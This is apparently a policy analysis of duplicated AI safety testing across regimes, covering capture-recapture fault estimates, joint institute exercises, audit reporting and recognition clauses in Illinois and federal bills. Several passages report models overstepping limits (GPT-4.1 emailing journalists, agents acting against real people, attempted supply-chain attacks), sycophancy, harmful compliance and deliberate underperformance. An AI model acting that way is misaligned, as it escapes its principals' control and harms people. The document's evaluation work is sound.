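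The most interesting objection is that each checker may rely on the others. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the September 11 attacks, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that hiring more guards for nuclear sites could make them less secure. He identified three mechanisms:

- Common-mode error: the extra component creates a way for the whole system to fail, as when one of the new guards is a thief.
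- Social shirking: each guard does less because others are on duty.
- Overcompensation: people feel safer and take more risks.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a simple security system as it gains guards. The results support two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. They show that these mechanisms can work as he described, but not how strong they are at real sites.

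Moderate shirking could cancel the benefit of a second AI tester. Suppose two independent testers would each detect 60% of faults if they worked alone. If each relaxes and detects only 35%, the pair detects 58%, slightly less than one diligent tester. The break-even point is about 37% each. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticises earlier work on duplicate agencies for treating what each agency does as fixed. One remedy is to publish what each tester did, so that shirking is visible. It also helps if the testers don't see each other's results until they have recorded their own.

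Overcompensation is more likely to come from the developer. A company might shorten its internal tests because three outside bodies will examine the model anyway, or release a riskier model because all three found no problems. Outsiders would find this hard to measure, but an auditor could compare the hours a company spends on its own tests before and after a new regime begins.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

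When two testers each list the faults they find, the overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many faults both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, was first used to count fish. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, the Danish scientist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord.

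Suppose one tester finds 30 faults in a model, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second tester found 12 of the first tester's 30 faults, or 40%. If that tester is equally good at finding the others, 24 must be 40% of the total, which gives 60:

N = N₁ × N₂ / n₁₂ = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the testers found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different faults, so an estimated 18 remain unseen. The margin of error is wide because the numbers are small. A version of the formula adjusted for small samples gives about 59 faults in total, with a 95% interval from 42 to 75, so the two lists are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 33 unseen faults.

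The estimate also depends on four assumptions, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out for medical records. In AI testing they would mean that:

- both testers examine the same version of the model;
- someone can tell when two reports describe the same fault;
- the testers work independently;
- every fault is equally easy to find.

Shared methods break the third assumption and make the estimate too low, because they increase the overlap, which the formula divides by. Suppose the two testers with a shared blind spot examine a model with 100 faults. Each finds 60, and 48 are on both lists, so the formula gives 60 × 60 / 48 = 75. The testers have found 72 between them, so only three faults seem to remain, when the true number is 28. The 25 faults in the blind spot appear on neither list, so they do not affect the estimate.

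Obvious faults also make the estimate too low, because both testers find them. If the testers divide the work, they find few faults in common and the estimate comes out too high. If they find none in common, the formula gives no estimate.

Other fields have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that its sources may not be independent, because the hospital doctors whose diagnoses feed one database often report the same cases to the others. It recommends using at least three sources. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that independence can't be tested with only two.

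Software engineering offers a closer comparison. According to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers introduced capture-recapture to the field in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after people had inspected a document or program. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the underestimates were substantial. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also expected underestimates and improved the results with a correction based on past experience. Frontier AI has no comparable record for calculating a correction, and few models get four independent tests for the same risk.

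The estimate is therefore best used as a warning, and a low one shouldn't reassure anyone. If two testers didn't divide the work and the estimate of remaining faults is still high, the model needs more testing. The method also needs lists of separate faults, such as distinct harmful behaviours, so it can't be applied to a single score on a capability benchmark.

Planted faults would give a much better estimate of r than guessing. A developer could train a copy of a model to have 100 known faults and give it to both testers without telling them what to look for. If each found 60 and they had 48 in common, the organisers would know that both had missed 28 and could calculate that r = 0.5. UK AISI has used an exercise of this kind, called an auditing game, to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones,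 so the result would still be approximate.

### Models that several parties have tested

The British and American institutes published their first joint test of a model in November 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) covered a model that Anthropic had released the month before. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024), the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", and only the American results were available for biology. So no second government check was published for biology, where missing a risk could do the most harm. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions that METR also assessed the model.

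The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 a month later. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions the tests but leaves out the results. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, cyber, and software and AI development. It describes some of the British methods and results in separate sections, which lets readers compare what each institute concluded. But neither joint test came with a count of the weaknesses that both institutes found, so outsiders can't work out how much the second institute added.

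The most informative case so far is the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models as well as its own, so both companies tested the same four OpenAI models and two Claude models.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half, which relied heavily on an automated auditor that held long simulated conversations with each model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and some went along with users' apparent delusions. All the models occasionally acted as whistleblowers. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 was in charge of a city's water during a drought and emailed journalists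 about unfair distribution.

OpenAI (2025) reported that many of these findings matched problems it was already working on. It named whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" as specialised areas that Anthropic had tested but it had not prioritised itself. OpenAI tested for hallucination, or made-up facts, which Anthropic had not chosen to focus on. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in these tests, and their accuracy was low when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. Claude was better than OpenAI's models at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them.

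Much of what each company gained thus came from asking different questions. Changing the method while keeping the question much the same also changed one result. On most of Anthropic's tests, o3 did at least as well as the Claude models. But its advantage over the Claude 4 models disappeared when Anthropic ran a second automated auditor, which chose its own lines of attack and made many short attempts. Both auditors and the graders were versions of Claude, so the two methods may still have shared blind spots.

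A second tester who doesn't know a model well can introduce new mistakes. In this exchange, GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because Anthropic had built its tools for Claude. Bowman and colleagues concluded that such exchanges take substantial logistical work and would remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, and that publishing test materials would often be easier to scale. OpenAI, however, found the tests fairly straightforward to run. Neither company published a matched list of faults, so outsiders can't apply capture-recapture to the results.

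In July 2026 the UK and US government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

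The assessment combines the two institutes' work into a single set of results, so it should count as one test for catching errors. The assessment's speed was useful because defenders learned what to expect before anyone could download the model. But the way Moonshot hosted the model let the institutes run only some of their tests, and the overall cyber score is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks. Adding another benchmark would have been more useful than repeating that one.

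Other findings from 2026 come from one tester, UK AISI. During a routine cyber evaluation, it discovered that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took similar actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These findings are important, but it is unclear from the institute's summaries whether the developers' own tests had already found the same behaviour.

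This lack of overlap data would be easy to fix. Whenever two parties test the same model for the same risk, they could publish how many faults each found and how many both found. Publishing these three numbers would rarely reveal confidential information. The testers would have to write down their findings before discussing them, because otherwise the overlap would show only how well they had communicated.

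### A rule for keeping, merging or dropping a test

The value of a second test can be written as the chance that the model has a serious fault, times the chance that the first tester missed it, times the chance that the second tester catches it, times the harm avoided. The harm avoided is zero if the finding arrives too late to act on.

In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of a fault that would cause $1 billion of harm, and the first tester misses 40% of faults. An equally good independent tester would catch 60% of those misses, so the second test is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 × $1 billion, or $12 million. If the two testers' misses are correlated, the value falls to $6 million at r = 0.5 and $1.2 million at r = 0.9. If the test costs $2 million, including delay and the risk of leaks, it is worth running when the tester is independent or r = 0.5, but not when r = 0.9. If the harm were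 only $10 million, even the independent test would be worth just $120,000. Real inputs would be uncertain, but the comparison shows why severity and independence should be considered together.

The table turns this into a rule. Keeping a repeated test means both regimes continue to run it separately. Merging means they run one test together and both use the result. Dropping means one regime stops running the test.

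| Harm if the fault escapes | Second test uses a different method | Second test uses much the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic or irreversible, such as help with a biological weapon | Keep, even at high cost | Keep the second team but change its method; merge if that isn't possible |
| Serious but repairable, such as widespread fraud | Keep if the cost is modest; otherwise merge | Merge |
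| Minor, or easy to correct after release | Merge if cheap; otherwise drop | Drop |

Under this rule, the British and American institutes were right to merge their first cyber tests of Kimi K3, because they had only days and limited access. A fuller test after Moonshot published the weights should have used different tasks and separate teams. For biology, two government institutes with access to the same model should both test it. One could use question sets while the other studies whether the model helps people with laboratory work. Routine tests for minor errors don't need a second government team.

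A merged test can keep some variety. Doran proposes that Congress should encourage duplication in the design of programmes and discourage it in their implementation. Under the same approach to evaluation, two institutes would each write half the tasks and one would run them all. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest consortia of auditors where no single organisation has enough expertise. Having one institute run the tests requires less access and exposes fewer secrets, but a mistake in running them would affect every result, so the second institute should at least rerun a sample.

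Before dropping a test, a regime should make sure the remaining tester has enough access and time, and is likely to keep them. If the remaining test is voluntary, the regime that dropped its test should be able to resume it quickly.

A regime also shouldn't drop a test for a severe harm just because it has found nothing new for a while. In the $12 million example, the second tester has only a 1.2% chance per model of catching something the first missed. Its test would find nothing new on three models in a row about 96% of the time, even though it is worth six times its cost. Planted faults are a better way to check whether the second tester is any good.

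## How to make one evaluator's results usable by another

A regime that merges or drops a test has to use someone else's results. This is hard because two evaluators can run a test with the same name on the same model and get different results without either making a mistake.

### Why the same test gives different results

Eight choices account for most of the differences:

- Model version: companies update models without always changing their names.
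- System prompt: these are standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, and they can make it more cautious or more compliant.
- Tools: a model that can run code may solve problems that it can't solve by writing alone.
- Attempts: a model that fails once may succeed on the fifth try.
- Elicitation: this is the effort that evaluators put into getting the model's best performance, for example by rewriting their prompts.
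- Language: a model may refuse a request in English and accept it in Telugu.
- Grader: people, answer keys and other AI models can score the same response differently.
- Safeguards: with safeguards on, a model may refuse to show what it knows.

The number of attempts can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Suppose a company's policy sets the danger threshold at half of a set of 100 hacking tasks. A model solves 20 of the tasks every time and never solves another 40. It has a 20% chance of solving each of the remaining 40 on any one attempt. If attempts are independent and a task counts as solved after one success, the expected number of tasks solved in k attempts is:

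20 + 40 × (1 − 0.8^k)

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Above the threshold of 50? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | No |
| 5 | 47 | No |
| 7 | 52 | Yes |
| 10 | 56 | Yes |

An evaluator who allows the model five attempts would report that it is below the threshold, and one who allows ten would report that it is above. The right number depends on the threat. A hacker who can easily retry and can tell when an attack has worked gets many attempts, but a hacker whose first failure alerts the defenders gets only one.

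The phrase "ten attempts" is also ambiguous. The result is still about 28 if the evaluator averages the ten scores, but 56 if the evaluator counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds. A reader can't convert one figure into the other without the results for each task. If they assumed that every task had the same 28% chance of success, they would predict 96 solved tasks after ten attempts instead of 56.

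### The joint testing exercises

The best evidence on how much these choices matter comes from an international network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024, which has tested models jointly to compare methods. Nine of the network's ten members, all except the US, took part in the third exercise, which appears to be the latest large one.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks | Languages |
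|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore ran the tests | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks: school maths, reading comprehension and multilingual questions | 14, on one benchmark |
| Second, results February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | 10 |
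| Third, results July 2025 | The same nine | Four tested models, names withheld | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks | 9, for fraud and data leaks |

In the first exercise, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step through the maths problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they set on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, the model's score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

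The reading test gave a wider spread, this time because the institutes deliberately chose different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US spent extra time on detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7. All three scores are valid, but a regime that measures the most a model can do should use the US score.

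The second exercise tested whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. The three lead institutes announced it in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), found that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, including in Mandarin and Japanese, but every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. Translation may account for part of that gap, because a literally translated prompt can keep English names or references to Japanese celebrities that make little sense in the new language.

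The third exercise moved from chat to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders judged one agent's behavior safe in 46% of fraud and data-leak tasks on average and the other's in 23%. The two AI graders disagreed with the humans in 15–36% and 23–41% of cases, depending on the language. In one task, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were usually more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin. A regime that relied on AI graders could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which languages are safer.

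An agent can also seem safe because it is bad at carrying out malicious instructions. One agent did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. Canada's institute, which analysed the Farsi results, suspected that the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, because its tools failed much more often in that language. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

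Even the way responses are counted can change a reported result. The chapter on Farsi gives the stronger agent's English pass rate as 57.1%, while the chapter on French gives 60%. Leaving out about eight of the 156 responses, for instance because nobody could assess them, could explain the difference.

For the hacking tasks, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes. They tried each of two open models ten times per task and then varied one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference:

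- Doubling the limit on the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.
- Two alternative prompts slightly lowered most scores.
- When the testers removed the tool for running Python, a programming language, the models often ran Python through another tool instead.
- A higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model and barely affected the other.

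The choice of benchmark mattered far more. The stronger model solved about 68% of the tasks in Intercode, a set of 79 hacking exercises, and about 11% in Cybench, a harder set of 40. Both test "cyber capability", so a report that gives only a percentage under that heading is almost useless. The number of attempts would also have mattered if the testers had counted any success as a pass, because the models solved 49% and 57% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others.

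Settings can matter more than this exercise suggests. The models tested were weak by today's standards, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could understate a more capable model's abilities. UK AISI has since found such an effect.

The tests also had faults. One Intercode task told the model to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

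### What a portable report must contain

A second evaluator can use a result if they can tell what it means without asking the first. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard checklist for this in *Audit Cards*. It covers six kinds of information, which they identified from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. They then checked how much of this information appeared in 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025.

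| Information | What the report should state | Reports that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Expertise, background and possible biases | 12 gave expertise, 3 gave background |
| Scope | What the evaluators tested and why, and what would make the result out of date | All gave some scope; none said when the result would expire |
| Method | Procedure, and how to interpret the scores | All, in varying detail |
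| Access and resources | Type of access, safeguards on or off, time, computing power and funding | 7 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the evaluators, and conflicts of interest | 3 |
| Review | Whether anyone checked the work, and how to correct it | 4 described a review before publication, 5 a way to send corrections |

Reports should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Eighteen reports gave some justification and 18 gave some limitations, but only 12 stated any assumptions. The survey measured what the reports disclosed, so a good test with a poor write-up would rate badly. It also stops in early 2025, before the agreements on embedded evaluators. Still, it shows that reports were weakest on access and independence, which another regime can't work out from the evaluation scores.

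The joint exercises suggest a more detailed list for the method:

1. The exact copy of the model, its system prompt and its safeguards.
2. The tools, temperature, token limit and number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or counts any success.
3. The effort spent on elicitation, including the prompts that the evaluators tried and rejected.
4. The language of each task, and who checked the translation.
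5. The grader, how often it disagreed with people, and how the evaluators counted responses that nobody could assess.
6. The result of every attempt at every task, with known faults in the tasks.

With the sixth item, a regime could recalculate the score under its own rules. For example, it could count the tasks solved at least once in ten attempts instead of averaging over the attempts, or leave out a task that turned out to be broken.

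Developers' own reports often don't give other evaluators what they need to use the results. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 12 model developers and found that an outsider could verify 21% of them using only what the developer had released. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to the materials needed for checking. A regime that wants to reuse a developer's tests should therefore ask for the underlying records.

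Some of those records are dangerous to publish. If a model succeeds at a test on biological weapons, the log could contain instructions for making one. Canada's AI institute recommends that evaluators be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold such details, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators can publish a report and put the dangerous details in a confidential annex for other evaluators with the right clearance. The public report should state what the annex contains, so that readers know what they haven't seen.

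Full reporting takes time that evaluators could spend on testing, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hardest on small organisations. Software can record most of the settings and results automatically, so evaluators should mainly have to document access, independence and the reasons for each choice. A common format would let readers compare reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents one, and EvalEval, the project that hosts the cards, lets anyone flag a wrong number if they have a source.

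### What each assurance level lets a reader conclude

A complete report can still rest on false information from the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit takes on trust:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the company. A reader can conclude that the system had certain properties when the auditor examined it, provided that the company's information was accurate.
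- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and covers risks across the company. A reader can conclude something about the company's practices as well as its products, and needs to trust its statements less.
- AAL-3 takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. A reader can rely on the conclusions more broadly, but can't rule out a determined deception.
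- AAL-4 involves continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A reader can conclude that the company did not deceive the auditor about anything that matters.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best existing practice at the start of 2026 and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a regime that required either now would get no audits or mislabelled ones.

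Suppose an AAL-1 audit finds that a company's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests. An evaluator in another regime could use this as evidence about the tested version, but couldn't conclude that staff use the same safeguards on internal models, because the audit didn't cover those models. An AAL-2 audit might cover them, but only if the auditor chose to, so the evaluator would still have to check the audit's scope.

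The levels don't measure how good the tests were. Two AAL-2 audits could allow different numbers of attempts and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A high level also doesn't mean the company did well, since an auditor could establish with great confidence that its security is terrible.

Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should come with the conditions under which it is valid, and should lapse automatically when they are no longer met. For the safeguards above, one condition might be that the company hasn't retrained the model or changed its filters. The company would have to tell everyone who relies on the audit about such a change, because an outside regime usually couldn't detect it.

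### What standards can settle

A technical standard can define terms, list the settings that a report must include and set minimum qualifications for auditors, but it can't settle how much risk is acceptable. In the hacking example, a standard could require evaluators to publish results for both one attempt and ten, but the regime would still have to decide whether to compare 28 or 56 with its threshold.

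The international bodies ISO and IEC have made the most progress on management standards. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. These standards could help Illinois decide who counts as a competent auditor, but they wouldn't make two tests of a model's biological knowledge comparable, because an auditor can certify a company's management without testing any model.

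The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems, and the two bodies missed the original 2025 deadline. Under the Act, developers of frontier models can rely on the Code of Practice until a suitable European standard exists.

AI 800-2, from the US standards institute NIST, deals more directly with comparing tests. It covers automated benchmark tests of language models, and the international network used it as a basis for its first guidance, completed in 2026. According to UK AISI, the network's guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, elicitation, the settings and scoring rules that affect comparability, and the logs that evaluators should keep. Both documents are voluntary. The network plans to cover agents next, where the third exercise found some of the hardest problems.

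Existing rules call for little information about the conditions under which evaluators work. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 governance frameworks, including laws, guidance and company policies, and found that only two called for reports to disclose the auditors' access and resources. Eight called for information on the integrity of the process, such as conflicts of interest. NIST's general framework for managing AI risk called for everything on the audit card except access and resources, and adding that item would improve it with little effort.

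*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which appeared on the OECD's AI policy site but doesn't necessarily reflect the organisation's views, connects standards with the wider system of testing. The roadmap proposes these steps:

1. Balance standard tests with tests adapted to particular languages, cultures and uses.
2. Test throughout a system's life.
3. Build a supply of qualified examiners and ways to communicate results without revealing company secrets.
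4. Adapt tests to each company's role, since the developer of a model and a business that uses it face different risks.
5. Develop the tests through an efficient process that draws on many countries and groups, and on work already under way. One example is NIST's "Zero Draft" project, which aims to speed up the writing of standards.

The roadmap argues that standard tests would cut companies' costs even if only some countries made them compulsory. This is plausible because a company could run a test once and send the result to several regimes. But the roadmap doesn't specify how much to standardise in the first step, which is the main point of disagreement.

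### Shared methods and shared mistakes

Common methods make results comparable, but they also make testers more likely to miss the same problems. If ten institutes used the Intercode task with the wrong file name, all ten would underrate the model on it, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

In the first joint exercise, the institutes discovered the problems with the maths test because their scores differed. If they had all used Singapore's code, they would probably all have reported about 90% and seen no reason to investigate.

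Standard tests are also easier to train for. A developer that knows the questions can raise a model's score without making the model safer, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in the training data. Every regime that used the test would then get comparable results that overstate the model's safety.

A good compromise is to standardise the records completely and the tests only in part. Every evaluator would run a small set of shared tests for calibration and add private tests of its own. If two institutes score the same model at 80% and 65% on the shared tests, they should find out why before comparing anything else. If they agree on the shared tests but get 60% and 30% on their private ones, the difference probably comes from the private tasks or from how well each institute elicited the model's abilities on them.

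The private tests would also help evaluators detect models that were trained to do well on the core. Suppose earlier models scored about the same on the core as on a private test of similar difficulty, but a new model scores 90% on the core and 60% on the private test. The developer may have trained the new model on the core tasks, and the evaluators should replace those tasks.

*AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a system that lets an evaluator apply the same audit to many products and publish overall findings without revealing the test data. The demonstration used software that picks out names in text, a much simpler technology than a frontier model. With frontier models, the evaluator also has to keep the questions from leaking during the test. If it uses the developer's online service, the questions pass through the developer's computers, so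 the access agreement should forbid the developer from keeping them or training on them.

When evaluators keep tasks secret, outsiders can't spot mistakes in them, such as a wrong file name. Evaluators could let one other institute inspect their private tasks in confidence, and publish tasks once they stop using them. They can also share some parts of a test and build others separately. Singapore and South Korea did this in a joint test of data leaks that they reported in June 2026. They agreed on the scoring criteria and the agent's main features, but each built its own test environment to find out whether the environment affected the results.

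This compromise requires each institute to be able to run tests itself, and not every participant in the second exercise could. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the ones in Japanese and Mandarin. Kenya's institute graded the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no record that the institute had direct access to the models or a right to repeat the evaluation. The institute could catch errors in the grading of Kiswahili responses, but it would have had a much harder time finding an error in Singapore's test software.

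## When one regime should accept another's evaluation or audit

A regulator that understands every setting in another evaluator's report must still decide whether to rely on it. Recognition means that one regime accepts an evaluation, audit or legal duty from another in place of its own, which saves money and evaluators' time. But if regimes accept each other's checks carelessly, developers can pick whichever checker is easiest to satisfy, and its standard then applies in all of those regimes.

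### Four things a regime can accept

| What the regime accepts | What it still decides for itself | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test results | What the results mean, and whether the risk is acceptable | Chemical regulators that use each other's laboratory data |
| An auditor's or regulator's conclusion | Whether to trust the body that reached it, and how to respond | Aviation authorities that approve an aircraft largely on another authority's findings |
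| Compliance with another law | Whether the other law is strict enough | Illinois's clause on federal rules |
| An agreement to be tested | Almost nothing | SB 3444, a rival Illinois bill |

If a model solves 28 of 100 hacking tasks, a regime that accepts only the raw results from another regime can compare that score with its own danger threshold. If it accepts the other regime's conclusion that the model isn't dangerous, it also accepts that regime's threshold. If it accepts compliance with another law, it may never see the score, so it has to judge the law instead. If it accepts a company's agreement to be tested, the company gets credit for signing even if the test goes badly or never takes place.

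### How Illinois would accept a federal rule

SB 315, the Illinois act that requires yearly audits from 2028, has the broadest recognition clause of the three state laws. In the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly, Section 17 works in five steps:

1. Designation: the state's emergency management agency consults the attorney general and lists on its website the federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that qualify. Foreign rules and other states' laws are not eligible.
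2. Equivalence test: the federal document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter, though it doesn't have to require reports to Illinois itself. It must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. It must also require large developers to undergo independent audits, under requirements substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.
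3. Declaration: a developer that wants to use the federal route tells the agency.
4. Deemed compliance: Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the state act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, until it withdraws its declaration.
5. Breach: if the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates Illinois law.

A federal rule that doesn't require audits can't qualify, because a rule has to meet all the conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also treats the audit requirement as a condition that California and New York lack. Illinois therefore appears to have nothing to designate at the end of 2026, since the president's June order on voluntary testing requires no audits. A future guidance document would be eligible in principle, but guidance usually makes recommendations, and the audit condition is met only if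 the document "requires" audits.

The last step protects Illinois if the federal government declines to enforce its own requirements. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* points out that the state's attorney general might then be able to enforce them. The protection may be incomplete, because the penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly text lists particular failures, such as skipping an audit or not reporting an incident. A company that broke some other federal duty might violate the act without facing a fine.

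The clause has other weak points. The condition on catastrophic risk concerns what the federal rule is intended to do, so a rule with the right purpose but poor methods could pass. Deemed compliance applies to "this Act", including its whistleblower protections, although none of the conditions mentions whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) lists only frameworks, audits and incident reporting as the duties that a federal rule could replace. A developer can also withdraw its declaration at any time. Requiring it to keep the declaration in place for a full audit cycle would stop it from switching between state and federal audits to avoid an awkward one.

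### Narrower clauses and a looser one

In California and New York, a designated federal rule can replace only the duty to report incidents, according to Morrison Foerster. A federal rule that doesn't require audits could therefore qualify in those states, but the developer would still have to publish and follow its safety framework. Illinois offers a larger exemption with stricter conditions, which seems appropriate.

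SB 3444 combined a low bar with a large reward. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as that bill was called, a developer would have been shielded from liability if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused $1 billion in property damage. It had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, follow the protocol before release, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could also meet the bill's requirements in one of three other ways:

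- by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements of the EU Code of Practice;
- by signing an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation;
- by complying with another state's substantially similar framework.

For the EU and federal routes, the developer also needed a safety protocol similar to the one in the bill. But the federal route didn't depend on whether the agency tested a model or what it found. If a test revealed a serious danger and the company released the model anyway, it could keep its legal protection unless a court found that it had acted recklessly. The EU route likewise depended on the developer's promise to be bound, with no check that it kept that promise. The bill named nobody to judge whether another state's framework was similar enough, and the act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping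 requirements, even weak ones.

OpenAI had asked California for much the same treatment in August 2025. In a letter to Governor Newsom, it proposed that the state treat developers as compliant if they signed up to a framework such as the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature passed California's law the following month without adopting this proposal.

A state could reasonably give some credit for such agreements. Federal testers have expertise and classified information that a state emergency agency lacks, and the credit might bring more companies into voluntary testing. But the state could wait until a test is complete and make the credit depend on how the company responds to the findings.

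### How developers would choose the easiest regime

Suppose three regimes each require an audit, and the audits differ as follows. The figures are invented.

| Regime | Cost to the developer | Serious breaches that the audit catches |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4 million | 80% |
| B | $2 million | 60% |
| C | $500,000 | 20% |

If all three audits are compulsory and their misses are independent, the developer pays $6.5 million and the chance that a breach goes undetected is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 6.4%. If each regime accepts either of the other audits, the developer buys only C's audit, saves $6 million, and 80% of breaches go undetected. Even a conscientious company would find it hard to justify spending another $3.5 million on an audit that no regulator requires.

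An equivalence test can prevent the worst of this. If A and B accept each other's audits but not C's, and C accepts both, the developer buys B's audit for $2 million and 40% of breaches go undetected. That is much better than 80% but far worse than 6.4%, so A may want to keep its own check for the most dangerous risks.

The problem could grow over time. Regime A's auditors would lose customers to C's, and A's legislators would face pressure to relax their rules to keep the work. This could happen even if no regime set out to be lax, because recognition without a test makes leniency commercially attractive.

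### The FRONTIER Act

Federal preemption avoids the need to compare state and federal rules, because federal law overrides state law. The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Congress has not passed it.

The bill would create two outside checks. One is a yearly third-party audit of whether each large developer followed its own framework, in terms very close to Illinois's. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. That definition would cover heavily funded start-ups whose revenue is too low to meet the states' $500 million test.

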